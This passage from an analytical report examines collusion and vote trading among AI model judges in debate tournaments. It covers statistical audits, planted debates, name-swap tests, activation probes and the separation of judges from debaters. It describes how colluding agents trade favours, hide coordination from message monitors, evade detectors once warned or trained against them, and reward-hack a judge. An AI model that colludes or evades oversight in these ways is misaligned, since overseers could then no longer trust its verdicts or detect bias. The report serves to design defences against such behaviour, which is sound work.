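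Secrecy made it harder both for partners to check on each other and for outsiders to spot a biased judge. Once the marks were anonymous, Zitzewitz could no longer separate a compatriot's favouritism from the other judges' response, so vote trading may have fallen while favouritism rose. Even so, the evidence is a reason not to rely on secret votes alone.

Judges also showed signs of trading favors between disciplines under the later system. A compatriot on a skater's own panel raised the skater's combined marks for execution and overall quality by 0.390 points, and a compatriot judging a different discipline at the same event raised them by 0.094 points. Checking each competition separately would have missed the second effect. For the same reason, a league that runs separate tournaments on law and economics should apply its rotation rules across both.

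The union also began to discard some judges' marks at random, for example three out of 12, so that colluding judges could not be certain of deciding the result. The discard added noise to the results. Without it, the silver and bronze medallists in the pairs event at the 2006 World Championships would have swapped places. On a panel of three debate judges, dropping one vote would add much more noise.

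Judges who meet repeatedly do not always trade favourable marks. *Ski Jumping Judging Bias* (2022), a blog post, quotes a study of about 15,000 jumps over seven seasons. Judges favoured jumpers from their own countries, but did not mark jumpers significantly differently when another judge on the panel was the jumper's compatriot. If ski-jumping judges had traded marks, as skating judges seem to have done, they should have given those jumpers higher marks.

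One possible reason is who picks the judges. Zitzewitz's earlier work found that national skating federations tended to choose judges with the strongest records of national bias, while a central body in ski jumping chose those with the weakest. The two sports differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. But it is a good reason for debate organisers to choose which version of each model serves as a judge, instead of letting developers choose.

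The voting rule may also affect how easily judges can collude. Before 2002, skating ranked competitors by their median placing, so five judges out of nine could decide first place whatever the other four thought. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006) suggests that discarding extreme scores so aggressively may make vote trading easier. Majority voting on a three-judge debate panel works the same way, since two judges who agree can outvote the third.

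### Where models differ from human judges

The human cases show that recusal can fail when judges have something to trade, but they are a poor guide to how often models would trade it. Reviewers and sports officials remember one another, have careers that depend on the results and can talk privately. Organisers can prevent models from remembering one another or talking privately. They can also hide votes from the models while keeping a full record for auditors, which makes collusion harder without making it harder to audit.

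Rotation is less useful for models than for human reviewers in one respect. Another copy of the same model has the same trained habits, whereas a dishonest reviewer's replacement may be honest. Organisers therefore have to rotate model families, and there are far fewer of those than there are conference reviewers.

Penalties may also work differently for models than for human judges. A skating judge who expects a suspension has a personal reason to refuse a deal. A penalty on a model's family, like a win, can affect the model's judging only through its prompt or its training. If the penalty reaches neither, *c* is zero however severe the penalty is, and rotation cannot bring the effective discount factor below *c*/*g*.

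## Audits: telling collusion from agreement

A penalty discourages vote trading only if organisers can identify the families that trade. This is hard to do from the voting record, where a vote that A gives B as a favour looks the same as one that B earned.

### What the voting record can show

An auditor can compare model A's votes for model B with neutral judges' votes on the same debates, because a strong debater wins votes from everyone. The auditor can then check whether B gives A extra support in return. Finally, the auditor can check whether each model supports the other more after receiving its vote and less after losing it. Two models with similar tastes could also favor each other more than neutral judges do, but their tastes would not normally change with each other's votes.

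In the six-family tournament, families A and B cast about six votes on each other's debates. If the debaters are evenly matched and both judges are honest, all six votes favour the other family with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. With 15 pairs of families, organisers can expect 15/64 ≈ 0.23 false alarms per tournament. Over two tournaments, they can expect only 15/4,096 ≈ 0.004 honest pairs to have all 12 votes favourable, so two tournaments are enough to expose a pair that always trades votes.

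A pair that trades only occasionally is much harder to catch. Suppose honest judges would support the other family with probability *p*₀, and the trading pair does so with probability *p*₁. The number of votes an auditor needs is roughly

*n* = [(2.71 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The 2.71 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% across all 15 pairs, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real lean. The last row of the table uses exact probabilities instead, since nine favourable votes out of nine pass the same threshold.

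| Votes for the partner | Votes needed | Tournaments | Extra wins per tournament for each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 313 | 52 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 76 | 13 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 32 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 9 | 2 | 0.75 |

At 60%, each partner would collect about eight extra wins before the audit was likely to catch the pair. Their developers would probably have replaced both models by then.

These figures assume evenly matched debaters. If A and B are both strong enough to earn 80% of honest votes, they will give each other six votes out of six in 26% of tournaments without any favouritism. To allow for this, the auditor can subtract the average vote of the other two judges from A's vote in each of B's debates. The subtraction adds noise, so if honest judges vote independently, the number of votes needed to detect a 10-point lean rises from 313 to about 475. Correlated error lowers that number,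 because judges who usually agree are a better standard of comparison. With the correlation of 0.44 that Kohli measured on RewardBench, about 265 votes would be enough. The auditor must still exclude any judge suspected of trading votes with B's opponent.

Organisers who repeat an ordinary test after every tournament will also raise more false alarms than they planned, since each check gives chance another opportunity. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe a standard remedy, though they leave large-scale testing of it to future work. Applied to votes, it works as follows:

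1. Give each pair a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 whenever one partner votes for the other, and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 whenever it votes against.
3. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 300.

An honest pair's score stays at 1 on average, because each vote is equally likely to multiply it by 1.2 or 0.8. The chance that it ever reaches 300 is at most 1 in 300, however often the organisers check. Across 15 pairs, the risk of wrongly flagging any honest pair is therefore at most 5%. A pair with a 10-point lean would take a little under 300 votes on average to reach the threshold.

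### Planted debates and changed names

Unlike a skating judge, a model can judge hundreds of archived debates in one session, so organisers do not have to wait 52 tournaments to collect 313 votes. They can also alter those debates to isolate what affects the model's vote.

Organisers could plant an error so that they know which side should win. They could take a real speech by B, replace a correct figure with one that its source contradicts, and set the speech against a sound one by C. If A votes for faulty speeches from B more often than for faulty speeches from other families, A is probably favouring B.

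Suppose honest judges miss the planted error and vote for the faulty side 30% of the time. An honest judge would then vote for the faulty side in five out of five debates only 0.24% of the time, so five planted debates could expose a judge that always supports its partner. Detecting a judge that votes for its partner only 10 percentage points more often than an honest judge would take about 275 debates. With a more obvious error, which misleads honest judges only 5% of the time, about 80 debates would be enough.

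Cahyono's colluding agents almost always refused to return a favour by approving work that had failed its tests, so an audit that plants only obvious errors could miss judges that help a partner only in close debates. Organisers therefore need to plant some close debates too, even though each one gives them less information.

An author-swap test changes the name on a speech but not the arguments, so differences in quality can't explain a changed vote. A judges the same debate twice, in separate conversations, with one speech credited first to B and then to D. Suppose crediting the speech to B instead of D wins it A's vote in 10% of debates, and nothing else changes A's votes. About 115 debates would then give an 80% chance of finding at least nine changed votes, all in B's favour. If changes were equally likely to go either way, nine would all favour B only once in 512 times. The test would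 need more debates if A's votes also varied randomly.

Names can affect judges' choices even when the judges have no favours to trade. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two summaries by the same language model, one labelled as a language model's work and the other as the work of traditional machine learning. Under the plain instructions, the labels moved 29% to 51% of the judges' choices towards the side they favoured. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges most commonly raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, whoever had produced it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models assessed 4,800 statements. The models agreed closely with one another when they did not know the source, but all four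 agreed less with statements attributed to Chinese people.

An auditor should therefore compare the effect of B's name with the effects of other rivals' names, and use debates on many subjects. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored texts an average of 0.28 points higher under rivals' names, but the difference was 0.77 points for one text on chess. An auditor who tested only that text would have greatly overestimated Claude's general bias.

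Even if A favours B on its name alone, that does not prove a trade, since A might just like B. To test for a trade, organisers can keep the debate and the names fixed and change the voting record that A sees, so that B has recently voted for A in one version and against it in the other. A judge that returns favours should support B more in the first version, while a judge that likes B's style should vote the same way in both. This resembles Tran and Yu's test for punishment. Organisers could also tell A that B will never judge it again and see whether A's support for B falls.

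These tests work only if the judge behaves as it would in a real tournament, so the audited copy needs the same instructions and memory. Claude and Gemini models may still recognise B's style under D's name. They could then favour B anyway, or realise that the debate is a test.

### Colosseum: comparing actions with messages

Collusion might seem quicker to find in messages than in votes. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the two kinds of evidence agree in teams of agents with a common goal, such as sharing out software tasks, scheduling meetings or managing hospital patients. It defines collusion as coordination by some of the agents that steers the team towards outcomes at odds with its goal, even if those agents exchange no favours.

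The formal version of the definition sets a threshold, Δ. A group of two or more agents colludes if its choices leave the team's total reward at least Δ below what the team achieves in normal operation. To see who benefits, Nakamura and colleagues use regret, which is the extra reward an agent could have earned from its best alternative action while everyone else's actions stayed the same. They then calculate

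coalition advantage = average regret of other agents − average regret of the coalition.

If the other agents could each have earned 4 more points and the coalition members only 1 more, the coalition advantage is 3. Separately, an AI judge reads the messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

The main experiment covered 19 models. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, with no instruction or hint to collude, and compared each team with the same team without the channel.

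| Effect of adding a private channel | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion score for messages | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The messages looked more collusive, but the agents with the channel did not reliably gain from it. Coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, and about half would show a rise by chance. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, it rose for 15. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but often choose non-collusive actions.

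In other cases, coalitions gained an advantage while their messages raised little suspicion. Across the 19 models, changes in the message score and in coalition advantage had a correlation of −0.24, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a larger follow-up with GPT-4.1-mini, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 points (95% interval 0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers had picked that model because it showed a large effect in the first experiment, so the result is only suggestive.

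An auditor who looked only at a debate panel's messages could therefore accuse judges that discussed a trade but then voted honestly, and miss judges that traded without discussing it. The regret measure would be hard to apply directly, because it requires a known reward for every action. Planted debates supply something similar, since organisers can count how many correct verdicts the panel lost because of a pair's votes. Nakamura and colleagues also knew in advance which agents might form a coalition, and most of their teams consisted of copies of one model. Debate organisers would instead have to search all 15 pairs of different families.

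### Detectors based on transcripts and activations

Some detectors use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) compared probes with text-only detectors. Committees of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents discussed a case for four rounds and then chose between two options, only one of which the evidence supported. In some committees, certain members had secret instructions to push the unsupported option. This setup is fairly close to a planted debate because the researchers knew the right answer.

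Each detector scored the committees before the vote, on cases and wordings of the brief that were not in its training data. The table shows how many attempts at collusion each detector caught while falsely flagging 1% of the other committees.

| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| AI judge reading the discussion (Qwen3-14B) | 10% |
| AI judge reading the discussion (Mistral-Small-24B) | 25% |
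| Classifier based on word counts | 20% |
| Probe trained on colluders and honest agents | 6% |
| Probe trained on agents that refused to collude as well | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions to join or refuse | 45% |

The text detectors had little to work with. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the wrong option before the vote.

The 86% figure overstates how well the probe detects collusion, because the probe mostly detected the brief. Mohsin and Rahman tested this with agents that received the brief but refused to follow it. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen non-colluder. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the brief and private messages from the agents' context. Debate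 judges that drifted into trading through experience would have no brief for the probe to detect.

The probe trained on decisions avoids much of this problem, because all the agents in its main comparison had the same brief and chose freely whether to follow it. But if 20 of 1,000 debates involved collusion, then at the rates in the table this probe would catch nine of them and raise about ten false alarms, so about half its alarms would be wrong. Organisers could reasonably use an alarm to choose which judges to test further, but not as grounds for a penalty.

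Mohsin and Rahman also trained some agents to collude without any mention of collusion in their prompts, which is closer to the case of a judge that learned during training to trade favours. The two stronger probes still ranked these agents well above honest ones, but neither was reliable at its original threshold. One flagged every colluding committee but also 21% to 28% of the honest ones. The other, the decision probe, flagged no honest committees but only 14% of the colluding ones.

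Performance also varies in unfamiliar settings. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on other tasks, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught 38% of collusive runs at a nominal 1% false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman point out that each such test had at most 36 honest runs, so a 1% rate means no false alarms. In a blackjack task where agents hid signals in table talk, the best methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all four models.

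Both teams also tried their probes on the peer-verification game, where nobody tells the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues' methods had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.73, and Mohsin and Rahman's probe had 0.50. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 in Mohsin and Rahman's test, because agents openly discussed their collusion in their messages to each other. The agents' later explanations revealed much less. In Rose and colleagues' runs, an AI judge found collusive reasoning in the stated reasons or reflections of only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. If debate judges can talk to each other, organisers should save those conversations and not rely on the reasons judges give for their votes.

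A threshold set on one task may not suit another. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee decisions and code review, its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. A debate league would have to reset the threshold using debates it had good reason to think were honest.

### Who audits, and how models learn to hide

Organisers can analyse votes, plant debates and swap names with ordinary access to the models, but probes need every judge's activations, which outsiders cannot obtain from a closed model. A developer could run the probe on its own model, but it would benefit if the audit missed a vote trade that helped that model. An independent auditor with access to the models would not have that conflict of interest.

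An AI auditor could read far more transcripts than people can, but organisers need to know what it misses. Nakamura and colleagues had three people and the study's AI judge, GPT-5.4, rate 36 transcripts under three sets of instructions. The AI judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as one human rater did, but the sample may be too small to show a real difference. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, gave lower collusion scores, so the choice of auditor can change how much collusion an audit finds.

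An AI auditor may make the same errors as the judges. If an unsupported figure persuades a judge, it may also persuade the auditor that the judge's vote was fair, and a second AI auditor may make the same mistake. Organisers can measure how often an auditor misses collusion by mixing transcripts of known collusion into the ones it reviews.

Such a check can still overstate an auditor's accuracy if the verdict reveals whether there was collusion. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, AI judges detected collusion with an AUROC of 0.97 when they could see the votes and 0.67 when they could not. A vote for the unsupported option was strong evidence of collusion in those committees. When a question is open, no one knows which votes are wrong, so 0.67 is a better guide to how an AI auditor would perform on real debates.

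Training models against a detector can teach them to evade it, because training rewards a judge equally for voting honestly and for favouring its partner in a way the detector misses. If judges learn to evade the detector, organisers catch fewer of them, and the expected penalty may become too small to deter trading.

Mohsin and Rahman tested a milder version of this by telling agents about the monitor. With the threshold unchanged, one detection method caught 87% of collusion attempts normally, 71% when the agents knew about the monitor, and 55% when colluders were also instructed to evade it. Much of the drop came from generally lower scores, so resetting the threshold recovered a good part of it. They did not train any agents to evade the monitor, which could be more effective than instructing them to. Warnings can also reduce collusion itself, though Cahyono's audit message did so sharply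 in only one of three models.

To make models less likely to learn to recognise an audit, organisers can keep detector scores out of training and reserve some planted debates and name swaps that no developer has seen. If a model passes the familiar tests but favours its partner in the reserved ones, it has probably learned to recognise the audit.

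## Keeping judges apart from debaters

Debaters can't return a favour to a judge that never debates. This makes *g* zero in the condition for a trade, *d* ≥ *c*/*g*, so even a small expected penalty makes a favour unprofitable, however patient the judge is. Organisers therefore don't need to catch most trades, hide names or limit how often two families meet. A separate judge also gains nothing by voting against a strong debater, because it has no ranking of its own to protect.

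This is the strongest structural remedy available, but it depends on finding judges that are truly separate and that judge well enough.

### Judges that are only partly separate

A seventh family, G, could serve as a permanent judge in the six-family tournament. But if G also competes in another league where B judges, the two can trade favorable rulings across leagues. The skating records suggest that human judges made similar trades across disciplines.

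G might also enter this league later. If B cannot return a favour until *t* tournaments from now, the returned favour is worth *gd*ᵗ to G today. With *d* = 0.95 and *c*/*g* = 0.2, G would have to stay out for 32 tournaments before doing B a favour stopped being worthwhile. Developers will probably have replaced both models long before then, so it matters more whether new versions inherit the old ones' memories or habits.

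Debaters could also offer a judge something other than a vote. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that debaters might try bribery or coercion, which can work even if they cannot carry out their promises or threats, as long as the judge believes they can. Organisers should test whether judges and debaters are isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another in July 2026.

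### What separation leaves in place

Separating judges from debaters ends reciprocal leniency and vote trading between them. It also makes hidden signals much less useful, since a judge that recognises a debater has nothing to gain by helping it. But a judge may still favour a debater it remembers as cooperative, or be lenient towards models that face shutdown, without expecting anything in return.

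Separating judges from debaters also leaves their shared defaults in place. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), which studied AI systems that debate using retrieved documents, found that leading models often agreed strongly as judges, partly because of their families and training data. Accuracy estimates based on that agreement did not reliably match the official scores. Three separate judges can therefore all agree for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

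Separation also does not stop opponents from going easy on each other. If a debate has one winner and every win counts equally, B and C cannot both gain by holding back, because one of them must still lose. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* notes that debaters have an incentive to collaborate when their rewards do not sum to zero. This could happen if organisers score debaters separately and advance everyone above a pass mark, or if a win is worth more to B than to C, as it was for sumo wrestlers who needed one more win to reach eight.

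### Judges with relatives in the debate

A judge that isn't one of the debaters can still belong to the same model family as one. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) excluded its seven debating models from judging, but drew three of its four candidate judges from families whose smaller models had done well in the same study. The judge it chose, Gemma-2-27B, was one of those three.

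Awuni and colleagues had four families of open models judge every pairing of one another's answers. Each answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges, with an average of 6.7 points. If all three permanent judges belong to B's family and each favours B by this average, B's chance of winning an evenly matched debate rises from 50% to about 60%, which adds 0.5 wins over five debates. B would then gain, without any trade, two thirds of what it could gain by trading with A. Organisers therefore still need recusal when they use separate judges.

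Excluding only the families known to be biased would be risky. *Play Favorites* found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. But Awuni and colleagues found a small preference in Llama too.

They also found a larger problem, unrelated to family. When they swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. These were older open models, and newer ones may do better, but organisers should still show every debate to each judge in both orders.

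### Dedicated judge models

Some developers train models specifically to judge, usually by fine-tuning a general model, which means training it further on examples of good verdicts. Such a judge has no debates to win, but it still belongs to a model family. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025), all the judges began as Llama or Mistral models and learned from explanations written by another model, the teacher. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that judges can favour models from their own family and models that learned from them. Organisers should therefore check which model a judge started from and which model taught it.

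Singh and colleagues trained dedicated judges to pick the correct answer from pairs written by older, weaker models, then had them judge pairs written by newer, stronger ones. On olympiad-style mathematics, every judge became less accurate, regardless of training method. Retraining on answers from the newer models helped. All the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training.

A debate league would face both problems, since debaters improve and topics change. It would also struggle to retrain its judges, because the method requires correct verdicts, which are not available for open questions.

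The evidence is mixed on whether specialised judges are better than general models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that fine-tuning improved judgments in most cases. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialised judges did not consistently beat general models, and that most favoured answers in a particular position. Both papers could be right if fine-tuning improves a judge without making it better than the strongest general models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges, including one specialised model, remained highly susceptible to several biases.

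A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it will judge debates. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) had models score debate speeches and compared their scores with those of human raters. Some models agreed with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, but Qwen-7B did better than the far more capable GPT-4o. Organisers should test candidate judges on debates instead of choosing them from a general ranking.

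### When a weaker judge gains from debate

If every leading developer enters the tournament, the models left to judge will probably be weaker than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when such judges benefit from debate. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. The paper compared this with consultancy, which has no critic.

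The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
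| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and judges often summarised its argument instead of testing it. The experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so it cannot show which matters more. The first gain also shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

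One critique was enough, as later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts and gave no measurable benefit. Organisers who suspect that opponents are going easy on each other could therefore ask an independent critic to comment once on each side's case before the judges vote. Elasky and colleagues did not test this against colluding debaters.

Every judge in the study came from the same developer as its debater. No rival family took part, so the shared developer could not tilt a verdict towards one. We can therefore learn little from the results about how a related judge would behave in a tournament.

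### People as judges

Carro and colleagues staged debates on little-known technology between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and one side always had to defend a false statement. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The table shows how often people and models chose the true statement before and after a debate. The researchers did not tell these models what to believe.

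| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People gained the most, but every model except Gemma was far more accurate than people before and after debate. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so debate could add little. When the researchers told half of the model judges to hold false beliefs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro started near 50% accuracy and gained 7 and 10 points. The study is good evidence that people can learn from debate, but not that they make better judges than models.

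Combining human votes improved accuracy. After the debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added nothing. Among model judges, requiring copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority often yielded to the majority even when they were right. Discussion improved accuracy on seven-judge panels drawn from a pool of five different models, though those judges also had different personas. Organisers who use separate models as judges should avoid a panel of copies and should not force the judges to agree.

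The two studies gave judges very different work, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether models benefit from debate. In Elasky and colleagues' tasks, a judge could test an objection by working through the code or the puzzle. Carro and colleagues' judges could not check a claim about 1970s aviation policy from the transcript, so they could only decide which side sounded more credible. Carro and colleagues also required debaters to defend assigned positions, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct solution.

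A debate about closing a city centre to cars falls between these cases. A judge can check whether a cited study fits the city, but not how much weight residents should give to convenience. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) suggests that debate may at least limit the harm a misleading speaker does. The two model judges in the study benefited more from a correct consultant than from a debate, but lost much more accuracy when the consultant was wrong.

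Human judges are affordable for a small tournament. With three judges for each of 15 debates, they would do 45 readings of 600 words each, the debate length Carro and colleagues used. A developer that trains its models on many thousands of debates could not pay people to read them all.

### How accurate separate judges must be

Replacing peers with weaker outsiders improves verdicts only if the outsiders' mistakes do less harm than the collusion their use prevents. In the earlier example, an honest peer judge picks the better side 70% of the time. The table shows how accurate each outsider must be for an independent panel of three to match a peer panel's average accuracy over all 15 debates. Even with three trading pairs, the peers' average stays above 70%, because only honest judges decide the three debates between partners.

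| Trading among the six families | Peer panel is right | Accuracy each outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 70% |
| One pair | 75.0% | 67% |
| Three pairs | 71.7% | 65% |

If only one pair trades, outsiders can be about three percentage points less accurate than honest peers before verdicts get worse. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 57.6% of the time. A panel of such judges would be right about 61% of the time, which is worse than a peer panel on which every family trades. But Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, so people might do much better on a local transport question. Organisers can test this with planted debates.

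Organisers who want to rank the families fairly might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate panel of honest outsiders, because its errors fall on every family, while a trading pair's errors always help the same two.

### When verdicts train the debaters

A fixed separate judge creates another risk if developers train debaters on its verdicts, because every debater can learn to exploit the same weaknesses in the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems.

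Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%. But without a word limit, the critic began winning almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made some criticisms harder to explain.

Debate can therefore protect a separate judge from being persuaded by bad arguments if organisers also restrict how debaters argue. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that learning through debate is brittle, and that accuracy may suffer disproportionately if the judge is not fully reliable. Developers can reduce this risk by training with different judges from those that decide the tournament.

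### Mixing peers and outsiders

If good outsiders are scarce, organisers could fill only some of the seats with them. The table shows what A's help is then worth to B, with the same expected penalty of 0.15 wins.

| Outsiders on each panel of three | B's debates that A judges | Extra wins for B | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
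| 3 | 0 | 0 | No trade possible |

Another scheme keeps the peer panels and spot-checks their verdicts. Suppose that after the peers have voted, three outsiders rejudge five of the 15 debates, chosen at random, and their verdicts replace the originals. B loses a third of its expected gain, which leaves 0.50 extra wins. This takes 15 outside votes and reduces the incentive to trade by the same amount as putting one outsider on every panel, which also takes 15. Spot checks give auditors a complete verdict from judges with no stake in the debates they recheck, while a mixed panel gives them one neutral vote in every debate.

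Sending only split verdicts to outsiders gives A a way to help B that random checks do not. If the other two judges both vote against B, A can force a review by dissenting. If they both vote for B, A can prevent one by agreeing. The rule may still seem more efficient, since without review a single traded vote can change the result only when the panel divides two to one. With independent judges, the rule does reduce the value of A's loyal vote, from 25 points added to B's chance of winning to 12.5. But if the other two judges agree 72% of the time, as Kohli's RewardBench correlation implies, the loyal vote is worth 18 points with the rule and only 14 without it.

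Outsiders' disagreement with a peer panel is weak evidence of collusion unless the outsiders are accurate. If a human panel is right 61% of the time and makes its errors independently of the peers, it would disagree with an honest peer panel in about 44% of debates, and with a panel on which every family trades in about 45%. An auditor could not distinguish the two with a few spot checks. Comparing A's votes for B with the outsiders' votes in the same debates would be more informative. Organisers could also use only confident human judgments. In Carro and colleagues' study, judgments with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total, so organisers would need more than three times as many readers.

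A model that checks a judge's verdicts should come from a different family. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen judge answered factual questions designed to trigger particular biases, and a second model reviewed its answers. On questions that tested deference to authority, a reviewer from the same family raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. A GPT-4o reviewer did better than the same-family reviewer on three of the four biases, though the best reviewer depended on the bias.

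Leagues that score debaters separately could instead use the lower of two judges' scores. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) did this with a GPT judge and a Gemini judge, and added a human evaluation that hid which system wrote each explanation. Neither judge consistently favoured models from its own family. Taking the lower score stops one judge from inflating a partner's result, but it also lets one judge lower a rival's, so the rule is safer when neither judge has an entrant in the tournament.
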